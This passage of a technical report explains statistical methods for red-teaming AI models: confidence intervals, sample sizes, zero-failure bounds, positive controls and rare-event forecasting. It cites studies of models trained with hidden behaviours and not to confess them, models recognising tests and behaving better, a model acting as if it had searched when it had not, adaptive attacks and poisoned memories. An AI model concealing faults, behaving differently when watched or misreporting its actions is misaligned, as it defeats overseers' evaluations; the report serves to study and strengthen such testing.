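In a beta-binomial model, each prompt has its own success rate, and these rates follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on the average rate μ and a concentration d, which is high when prompts have similar success rates. The correlation between attempts at the same prompt is ρ = 1/(d + 1), so ρ = 0.5 corresponds to d = 1. With that correlation and an average rate of 70 percent, many prompts work almost every time, a smaller group almost never works, and relatively few are in between. The software estimates μ and d together from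 the number of successes for each prompt.

Bowyer and colleagues tested this model on simulated clustered data. Only the Bayesian version of the clustered model had the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals that ignored the clusters had the wrong coverage, as did normal-approximation intervals with the usual correction for clustering when the sample was small.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a related method that uses a mixture of beta distributions to predict success over many attempts from a few. With 10 trials per task, it cut the average error in one measure of success over 60 attempts from 11.95 to 4.89 points. When the tester had already run as many attempts as the measure required, the raw success rates did better on two of the three datasets. The method is therefore useful mainly for predicting success over more attempts than the tester has run.

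*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions from which the test could have been drawn. For a red team that runs 100 attacks, the first corresponds to how often those 100 attacks succeed, and the second to how often attacks of that kind succeed.

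The two quantities need different intervals. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with 5 responses each, a 70 percent success rate and ρ = 0.5, the variance of a single result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Half of this variance is between prompts and half is within them.

- For the fixed list, only the variation within prompts matters. The standard error is √(0.105/500), or 1.4 points, and the interval is about ±2.8 points.
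- For the wider population, the choice of prompts adds its own uncertainty. The standard error is √(0.105/100 + 0.105/500), or 3.5 points, and the interval is about ±7.0 points.

Treating all 500 responses as independent gives an interval of ±4.0 points, which is too wide for the fixed list and too narrow for the wider population of attacks. With unlimited reruns, the interval for the fixed list would shrink to zero, but the interval for the wider population would remain at about ±6.4 points. A developer who reruns a fixed list many times can therefore report a very precise success rate that is only a rough estimate for other attacks.

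Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models for estimates about the wider population of questions. In a simple version, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the sum of a term for the AI model and a term for the question. The question terms are random draws from a common distribution, so the analysis can estimate how much questions differ without fitting a separate fixed value for each one. They applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the publication, the mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals. Some pairs of language models differed significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population.

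The analysis also distinguishes between results with the same average. A set of models scored roughly 83 percent on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. On the task that asks about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the task that asks whether arguments are logically valid, scores differed less between questions, but the answers to each question varied more between runs. Two assistants with the same attack success rate could differ in the same way. A few prompts might nearly always work against one assistant, and the developer can find and study those, while almost any prompt might occasionally work against the other.

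These gains depend on extra assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed. NIST's benchmarks also measure correct answers rather than successful attacks, and using a mixed model does not make a hand-picked list of attacks a random sample.

### Comparing two versions of a system

A developer who has retrained a model often wants to show that fewer attacks now succeed. This takes far more data than estimating one rate, because both rates are uncertain and the difference between them is smaller than either. For separate samples of equal size, the number of trials per version is approximately

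n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. z_α sets the risk of reporting an improvement when there is none, and z_β sets the power, the chance of detecting a real improvement. The figures below use a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. A one-sided test can detect only an improvement, while a two-sided test can also detect that the new version is worse.

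| True rate, old to new | Trials per version, one-sided | Trials per version, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 15% | 93 | 118 |
| 10% to 5% | 340 | 432 |
| 2% to 1% | 1,824 | 2,316 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 3,679 | 4,670 |

Every row describes a halving of the success rate, but the last needs about 40 times as many trials as the first. The figures in the last row come from Kaur, who also calculated the chance that existing test sets would detect a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent. The chance is only 22.6 percent for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and 18.7 percent for HarmBench, which has 400.

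Suppose attacks succeed on 5 of 520 prompts against the old version of a model and on 2 of 520 against the new one. If the versions were equally safe, seven successes would split at least this unevenly about 45 percent of the time, so the 60 percent reduction is weak evidence that the new version is safer.

Sending the same prompts to both versions can reduce the number of prompts needed. Some prompts are strong against both versions and others weak against both, and a paired analysis removes that shared variation. Suppose 20 of 200 prompts succeed against the old version and 10 against the new. Analysed as separate samples, the fall of 5 points has a normal interval from −0.1 to 10.1 points, so the fall could be due to chance. But suppose 9 prompts succeeded against both versions, 11 only against the old one and 1 only against the new one. The paired analysis compares only the 12 prompts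 whose results changed. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur about 0.6 percent of the time. An auditor needs the results for each prompt to make this calculation, because the two totals do not show how many prompts succeeded against both versions.

Comparing attack success rates also requires the same denominator on both sides. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how often poisoned memories change the behaviour of AI agents, counting only the queries that each model handled correctly without the poison. This isolates the effect of the attack, but each model has its own set of eligible queries, and the researchers caution that the rates are not a direct ranking of the models by safety.

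Missing responses can change a denominator too. The study *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) planned 22,500 pairs of attacks and responses but analysed 20,812, because some model responses failed. Under the rule for missing paperwork, an auditor would count the missing 7.5 percent as successes. This could raise a success rate by up to 7.5 points, many times the sampling error in a dataset of this size.

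### Stopping early and reporting the worst result

The binomial formulas assume that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. A red-teamer looking for a jailbreak usually stops after finding one, which breaks this assumption. For example, a red-teamer who stops after succeeding on the eighth attempt might report a rate of 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent.

Testers who stop at their first successful attack report rates that are too high on average. If the true rate is 5 percent, one tester in twenty succeeds on the first attempt and reports 100 percent, and the average reported rate across all testers is about 16 percent. The testers' Wilson intervals contain the true rate only about 85 percent of the time, mainly because a success within the first three attempts produces an interval entirely above 5 percent.

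The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials beforehand and complete them all, even after a success. A tester who has already stopped at the first success can calculate the interval from the number of attempts it took. If p is the attack success rate, the probability that the first success comes on attempt n is (1 − p)^(n − 1) × p. A first success on the eighth attempt gives an exact 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 41 percent. The result still shows that the jailbreak can work, but it provides very little information about how often.

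Testers who want to check results as they arrive can use a sequential design, which divides the permitted 5 percent error among a planned series of checks. A confidence sequence stays valid no matter when the tester stops. Both produce wider intervals than a fixed sample of the same size.

Choosing which result to report causes a similar error. Suppose a red team tests 20 categories of harm with 50 attacks each, and the true success rate is 10 percent in every category. In about 70 percent of such tests, the worst category will have at least 9 successes, or 18 percent, by chance. If it has 10, its ordinary Wilson interval is 11.2 to 33.0 percent, which excludes the true rate. The red team would then wrongly conclude that the model is weaker in that category than in the others.

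The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of results the tester chose from. With 20 categories, each interval needs 99.75 percent confidence instead of 95 percent. The worst category's interval widens to about 8.2–41.0 percent, which contains the true rate of 10 percent. The chance that any of the 20 intervals misses its category's true rate stays at about 5 percent.

Two other corrections are common when researchers run many significance tests. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with the strictest threshold and relaxes the threshold for each larger one. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni but detects more real differences. The study of red-teaming instructions used it for pairwise comparisons. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*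 (2026) applied it to its main tests and labelled the remaining analyses as exploratory. That is sensible for research, but a certificate covering 20 categories needs the stricter protection of Bonferroni or Holm, since a reader may rely on any one category.

The red team can also solve the problem by using its first results to pick the worst category, then estimating that category's rate from new attacks alone. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) combines both remedies. Its method selects instructions for an AI filter on one set of data, then uses separate data to put an upper bound on the share of attacks that the filter misses. It uses Clopper-Pearson bounds, with a Bonferroni correction because several candidates may reach the final stage.

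No correction for testing multiple categories is needed if every category must pass. When one category truly exceeds the limit, the system can pass only if its test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. However, this rule gives a safe system 20 opportunities to fail.

### Certified bounds for conversations

Attackers often hold conversations instead of sending single prompts, and there are too many possible conversations for a fixed list to cover. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) define a probability distribution over conversations and then apply the exact interval to them. They call this framework C3LLM.

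For each of 68 harmful goals, 28 chemical or biological and 40 concerning cybercrime, the researchers had language models write related but less harmful questions, and kept 100. They linked questions that were similar in meaning, which produced a graph, or network. A conversation is a sequence of questions from it, and the researchers defined four ways of drawing one:

- **Random questions:** each question comes from anywhere in the graph, with a 20 percent chance of an added jailbreak prompt.
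- **Linked path:** consecutive questions are neighbours in the graph, as in a natural conversation.
- **Linked path with a harmful end:** the last question must be close to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive path:** the next question tends to move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

The researchers drew 50 conversations for each goal and method and ran them on the target model. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether any response revealed the harmful information. Each conversation counts as one trial, so the number of successes in 50 gives an ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval, even for the adaptive method.

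For cybercrime goals, the typical bounds with random questions were 72.1 to 93.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0 to 7.1 percent for Amazon's Nova Premier. For Claude Sonnet 4, they were 2.8 to 20.5 percent with random questions but 19.5 to 46.7 percent on linked paths with a harmful end. A certificate that gave only the random-question bounds would make Claude Sonnet 4 look much safer than it was against a more purposeful attacker.

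These conversations also exposed weaknesses that single questions missed. For DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower bound was more than 5 points above the success rate of single questions in 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and method. It was more than 5 points above the success rate of a fixed set of five-question conversations in 22 combinations. Wang and colleagues describe the comparison as rough because the fixed tests draw on different populations.

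The guarantee covers only one goal, one way of drawing conversations and one model under fixed settings. In at least 95 percent of repeated tests, the interval the method produces will contain the probability of a response judged catastrophic. With 68 goals and four ways of drawing conversations, there are 272 intervals per model, and up to about 14 of them could be expected to miss the true probability. The published figures are medians of the lower and upper bounds across goals, so they describe a typical goal and are not 95 percent intervals.

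A lower bound above zero shows that the failure is not a one-off, but plain sampling often can't provide one for well-defended models. Harmful responses to a given prompt may be so rare that the sampled lower bound is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for single prompts that steers the choice of tokens towards harmful outputs and still obtains a mathematically valid lower bound on their probability under normal use.

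The upper bounds in C3LLM need more caution. They apply only to conversations drawn from the 100 questions by the stated procedure, and an attacker can write other questions. They are also averages over many conversations, so an upper bound can be low even if one conversation works every time, just as an average can be low even if one jailbreak template is effective.

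## What a test with no successful attacks can show

In a compliance file, developers most want to cite a red-team test that found nothing harmful. Suppose a tester sends an assistant 520 attacks, the number in AdvBench, and none succeeds. An assistant that fails on average once in a thousand attacks would still produce this result more often than not.

### The zero-event bound and the rule of three

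If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, all n attacks fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that probability is exactly 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 attacks, the bound is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. It comes from the same equation that gave the sample size of 59 invoices, solved for the rate instead.

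When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to physicians in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero. They recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients. With 10 trials, the rule gives 30 percent and the exact formula gives 26 percent.

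A two-sided 95 percent interval for the same 520 attacks has an upper limit of 0.71 percent, because it allows only a 2.5 percent chance of error on that side. A compliance file therefore has to state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) raises a different objection, from Bayesian statistics. A cautious 95 percent bound can mislead when someone uses it in a later calculation. Suppose a developer must choose between two safety filters, one with no misses in 10,000 tests and the other with no misses in 100. If the developer treats the bounds as estimates, the second filter will look a hundred times worse, although it may only be less tested. The paper recommends stating a prior openly and basing it on all the available information. Even priors intended to be neutral can give different bounds. For 520 trials with no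 successful attacks, a uniform prior gives an upper bound of 0.57 percent, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.37 percent.

Kaur uses the term false certification for a clean result from a system whose true rate is as high as the one the tester fears. Its probability is simply (1 − p)^n:

| True rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
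|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that produces harmful output on 1 percent of prompts can still be falsely certified if no attack in the test succeeds. To keep the chance of this below 5 percent, a test needs 299 prompts. If the harm rate is 0.1 percent, it needs 2,995. Of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined, seven have at least 299 prompts, but none has 2,995, and the largest has 2,100.

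### How far a clean result should shift the odds

An upper bound does not tell a regulator how much to change their mind. Kaur approaches that question by comparing two hypotheses. Under elevated risk, the system fails at a rate p_u, and under acceptable risk it fails at a lower rate p_s. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk. For a clean result in n trials it is

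Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The regulator multiplies the odds of elevated risk before the test by Λ₀ to get the odds after it. Suppose p_u is 0.1 percent and p_s is 0.05 percent. A clean result on 520 prompts then has a probability of 59.4 percent under elevated risk and 77.1 percent under acceptable risk, so Λ₀ is 0.77. A regulator who began at even odds should lower the probability of elevated risk from 50 percent to only about 44 percent. If the rates are instead 1 percent and 0.5 percent, Λ₀ is 0.073 and the probability falls to about 7 percent, because the same clean result is stronger evidence when the failure being tested for is more common.

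To reach a chosen threshold τ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]

trials. A τ of 0.1 means that the clean result must cut the odds of elevated risk tenfold. Kaur gives these sample sizes for the case where the acceptable rate is half the elevated one:

| Reduction in the odds of elevated risk | p_u = 1% | p_u = 0.1% | p_u = 0.01% | p_u = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
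| 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The threshold follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Release has the lower expected cost when the odds of elevated risk after the test are at most 1/L. Those odds equal the prior odds O₀ multiplied by Λ₀, so the clean result has to satisfy

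Λ₀ ≤ τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

With L at 100 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01 and the tester needs 915 clean trials at a 1 percent rate. If the regulator instead puts the probability of elevated risk at 10 percent before the test, the prior odds are 1 to 9, τ rises to 0.09 and 478 trials are enough. If the regulator starts at 80 percent, perhaps because an earlier version failed badly, τ falls to 0.0025 and the tester needs 1,190 trials. A developer and a regulator with different priors can therefore agree on the costs and the data but disagree about whether the test was large enough.

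Kaur also solves the formula for the lowest harm rate that a given budget can address. With at most N trials, and r for the ratio p_s/p_u, that rate is about

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

With 100,000 trials and r at 0.5, a clean result can halve the odds only if the elevated rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. A hundredfold reduction requires a rate above about 9 in 100,000. Kaur proves that a feasible number of clean trials can achieve a given reduction if and only if the elevated rate is above the threshold for that reduction. For categories that may fall below the threshold, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, he recommends that developers stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. He does not claim that any particular category is below it, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

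The boundary applies to the rate of whatever the judge counts as a failure. A stricter judge that also flags borderline responses raises that rate, which can make a category practical to test. A result with no failures then covers a broader kind of failure than the one the regulator was worried about.

All these figures assume nearly independent trials, and correlated prompts make false certification more likely. In the extreme case, if 520 prompts came from 26 templates and every prompt from a template gave the same result, the test would amount to 26 trials, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57 to 10.9 percent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives conservative bounds for failure-free software tests, and the calculation includes the assessor's doubts about independence. An auditor could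 use that approach when the tester cannot estimate the correlation.

### A clean sheet against a single failure

Suppose one of the 520 attacks succeeds. With the same two hypotheses, the likelihood ratio becomes

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

At rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the likelihood ratio is 1.54, so a single failure raises the odds of elevated risk by about half. Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. A single failure is 0.625 bits of evidence for elevated risk, and a test with no failures is 0.375 bits of evidence for safety.

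The two results carry equal evidence when the elevated rate is about

p× ≈ ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

which Kaur calls the crossing rate. For 520 prompts and r at 0.5, it is 0.133 percent. Below this rate, the single failure is the stronger evidence, and above it the clean sheet is. At an elevated rate of 1 percent, the clean sheet carries 3.8 bits and the single failure 2.8.

In that last comparison, both results favour the safer hypothesis. A system with a 1 percent failure rate would fail about five times in 520 attacks, so even one failure is fewer than expected. Kaur notes that a single failure favours neither hypothesis at twice the crossing rate, here 0.267 percent, and favours the safer one above that. A clean sheet therefore outweighs a failure that supports the opposite conclusion only between 0.133 and 0.267 percent. This is much narrower than his general statement that a clean sheet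 is the stronger of the two observations above the crossing rate.

### Choosing the acceptable rate

Most of Kaur's figures use an r of 0.5, because developers most often claim to have halved a harm rate. A regulator may consider only a much safer system acceptable. For different values of r, the table shows the number of clean trials needed to reduce the odds tenfold when the elevated rate is 1 percent, and the crossing rate for 520 prompts.

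| Acceptable rate as a share of the elevated rate (r) | Clean trials for a 10-fold reduction | Crossing rate at 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,281 | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 458 | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 255 | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 232 | 0.45% |
| approaching 0 | 230 | grows without limit |

As r approaches zero, an acceptable system is almost certain to produce a clean result, and Λ₀ approaches (1 − p_u)^n, the probability of false certification. The figures of 299 and 2,995 prompts come from this formula, which does not contain r. When r is 0.5 and p_u is 1 percent, reducing the odds twentyfold takes 595 clean trials, about twice as many as 299.

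A single failure becomes much stronger evidence against a system as r approaches zero. One genuine failure then almost rules out the hypothesis that the system is acceptable, because an acceptable system would almost never fail. No failure-free test of a fixed size can give equally strong evidence that the system is acceptable. A regulator who can tolerate only a negligible failure rate should therefore give a single failure far more weight than it has in the calculations with r at 0.5.

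### Whether the test would have found the fault

A weak attack can produce a clean result against almost any system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-examined MetaSecAlign, a defence for AI agents with a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on a fixed benchmark. In the same setting, an attack that searched for weaknesses in the defence succeeded 96 percent of the time, so the 2 percent figure depended as much on the earlier attacks as on the defence.

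Kaur therefore replaces the two harm rates with two properties of the test procedure. The rate q₁ is the probability that the procedure elicits harm from a model with the fault, and q₀ is the probability that it does so from an acceptable model. For n clean repetitions,

Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

Suppose a red-team procedure finds a successful attack with probability q₁ = 0.9 if the model has the fault and q₀ = 0.1 if it doesn't. A clean result then has a probability of 0.1 with the fault and 0.9 without it, so one clean repetition reduces the odds that the model has the fault ninefold, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. Fixed prompts with harm rates of 0.1 percent with the fault and 0.05 percent without it would need about 4,400 clean responses to provide the same evidence. If q₀ were 0.85 instead, one clean repetition would multiply the odds by 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds. Five would provide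 2.92 bits in total, less than one clean repetition of the first procedure. If both rates were 0.9, a clean result would provide no evidence about the fault.

q₀ could be as high as 0.85 if the judge counts any name and address as a leak, even one that the model invented. The procedure would then "succeed" against almost every assistant. An attack success rate measured on faulty models gives only q₁, which isn't enough to tell a useful procedure from a useless one. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula and did not measure them on a real procedure.

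Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a reference model that is known to have the fault. The tester runs the whole procedure on this model and records how often the procedure finds the fault. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate, and that without that rate nobody can judge how strong a clean result is as evidence.

A few runs on a positive control leave q₁ very uncertain. If the procedure finds the fault in 9 of 10 runs, the exact 95 percent interval for q₁ is 55 to 99.7 percent. With q₀ at 0.1, a clean repetition divides the odds of a fault by nine if q₁ is 90 percent, but only by about two if q₁ is 55 percent.

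*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides positive controls on a larger scale. It uses 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator investigated each model 16 times, ending each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. This rose to 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, a second model that wrote varied passages for the tested model to continue.

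If the investigator never reported these faults in a sound model, a clean run at the average detection rate of 35.5 percent would reduce the probability of a fault only from 50 to 39 percent. But detection rates varied widely between faults. With chat access alone, the investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. A clean run would cut the odds of the first fault sixteenfold and those of the second by about a quarter. Giving the investigator summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool, changed the counts to 37 and 41, respectively. The positive control therefore has to have the particular fault the auditor is worried about, and the tester has to use the same tools on the control and the audited model.

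The way developers plant a fault also affects how easy it is to find. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and most of that gain disappeared when the models were trained more strongly not to confess. A fault that arises by accident may resemble neither kind of planted fault.

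*AuditBench* success rates estimate only q₁. The investigator always makes ten guesses, and the scorer checks them against a known answer. An auditor with an unfamiliar model has no known answer and would also need to know q₀, the rate at which the guesses wrongly attribute a flaw to a sound model. When the auditor cannot measure q₀, Kaur suggests using an upper bound on it, which gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

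*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes tests of whether a model with a planted fault is a good stand-in. The model should reliably show the fault but otherwise remain as capable as the original model. Most of the earlier studies the paper compares reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but few checked general chat ability or whether the model's reasoning still looked natural. A stand-in damaged by its training may be easier to catch than a capable model with the same fault.

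### Long campaigns and multi-step tasks

A hundred failed probes within one expert's campaign are weak evidence of safety, because the whole campaign counts as one trial. If the expert misunderstands the system at the start, all hundred may fail for the same reason. Treating the probes as independent would give an upper bound of 3 percent on their success rate. Counting the campaign as one trial gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the chance that another campaign succeeds. Five campaigns with no successful attacks lower that bound to 45 percent, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5 percent.

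A single campaign can still be informative if a positive control shows that the procedure discriminates well, as in the example with q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1. But testers also have to estimate those rates from whole campaigns.

Testers sometimes avoid running full campaigns by dividing a dangerous task into stages and starting the agent from a prepared position at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show that what a test with no successes can show then depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. They reanalysed a test that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided runs at each of four stages. They asked how many attempts an agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence.

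If each of an attack's four stages had a success rate of 8.8 percent, 40 test runs at one stage would all fail with a probability of 2.5 percent. An agent that returns to the beginning after each failure has to pass all four stages in a row, which has a probability of about 0.006 percent on each pass. Counting each try at one stage as an attempt, its chance of completing the attack stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact calculation. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, so its chance stays below 1 percent for only 10 attempts.

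Both figures are valid only if the agent's chance of success at any point in deployment is no higher than the rate for the prepared stage, whatever has happened before. Testing the stages separately cannot establish this. Suppose both stages of a task depend on the same security hole, which is open in 10 percent of campaigns, and the agent succeeds at both stages when it is open and fails at both when it is closed. Separate tests would show a 10 percent success rate for each stage, and multiplying the two would give 1 percent for the whole task, but the true rate is 10 percent because the agent succeeds at both stages in the same campaigns.

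### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A prompt that draws only refusals may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6 percent of the requests drew a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

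*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to predict what will happen with many more prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer prompts.

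For example, suppose 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and 1 prompt in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. If p is this minimum probability, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when prompts are ten times rarer. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in rarity, 1 prompt in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability of at least 0.2 percent, and 1 prompt in 100,000 will have a probability of at least 1.7 percent.

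The researchers tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close, and the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. A tenfold error could easily change a release decision. The method also depends on only ten observations, and the researchers checked it only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test.

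This method requires the small probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, so a log containing only refusals is not enough. Jones and colleagues mostly obtained these probabilities from the model's token probabilities for a specific harmful text, which can miss other wordings of the same information. They also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt.

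Other methods estimate the small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) separates methods that search for rare prompts from those that estimate rare responses to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues estimate rare responses with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from it, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that is a thousand times more likely under the altered model counts as one-thousandth of a harmful answer. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, a tester who drew 500 ordinary samples would see no harmful answer about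 95 percent of the time.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not use the altered model. The method pauses partway through generating many responses, copies those that seem to be heading towards harm and drops some of the others. It then adjusts the weights of the remaining responses so that the total probability stays the same. The estimated probability of harm is correct on average even if the method chooses the wrong responses to copy. Bad choices make the estimate vary more, though, so a single run can still miss the harm and return zero.

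Kaur writes that his boundary would move if someone found a procedure for which the work required grew more slowly than 1/p as harm became rarer. Reducing the work tenfold or twentyfold would help with some categories, but these methods estimate the risk for one prompt at a time, and that risk can change greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 percent. Both methods also need a judge that reliably recognises harm and access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack.

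### From test prompts to deployed use

A clean result on test prompts does not by itself put an upper bound on the failure rate in deployment. Suppose all 520 test prompts are in English, the assistant leaks data whenever someone asks in Spanish, and almost all its users write in Spanish. The test finds no leaks and the bound of 0.57 percent is correct for English prompts, but the deployed assistant leaks nearly every time. Kaur argues more generally that the inputs that cause failures can be almost absent from the test distribution and make up almost all of the deployment distribution, so the tester needs a further assumption that links the two.

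Engineers who test protection systems, such as those that shut down a plant in an emergency, face the same problem. They normally test each class of demand in proportion to its frequency in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to calculate a bound when the test proportions differ from those in operation. Suppose 500 of the 520 clean prompts were in English and 20 in Spanish, but deployed use is split equally between the two languages. The assistant could leak on 13.9 percent of Spanish prompts and still have a 5 percent chance of passing all 20, so the bound on the deployed rate is about 7 percent instead of 0.57 percent. With no Spanish prompts in the test, the bound would be at least 50 percent. The 7 percent bound also assumes that the Spanish prompts in the test resemble the ones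 that users send.

Kaur compared the test suites AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this does not show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could answer that question.

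A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the records from each traditional test as tests, and 5.4 percent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, a result with no successful attacks overstates its safety. A positive control that does not react to tests in the same way will not reveal the problem, because the procedure's q₁ will be lower on the target than on the control.

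The OpenAI researchers try to reduce both problems by replaying real conversations. They take the opening of a past conversation, remove the old model's next reply and have the new model write one. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the deployed rate, which the developer can check after release. Most forecasts for the GPT-5 series were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The worst was 21 times too low. The researchers forecast that the model would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and they observed 35.2. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they were more accurate for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

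An outside auditor can use public conversations instead, but with less accuracy. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Neither source covers every kind of use. The private sample excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, and past conversations cannot include attacks nobody has tried yet.

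Tests that replay ordinary use can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of missing it is about 90 percent. By the rule of three, a million conversations without a failure give a 95 percent upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, which is thirty times the rate of that failure.

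## Experiments on repeating the same output

The most direct way to check an entry in a red-team log is to send the same prompt again and compare the responses. A hosted model often gives a different response, even at temperature zero with a fixed seed, because of the slight shifts in token scores mentioned earlier.

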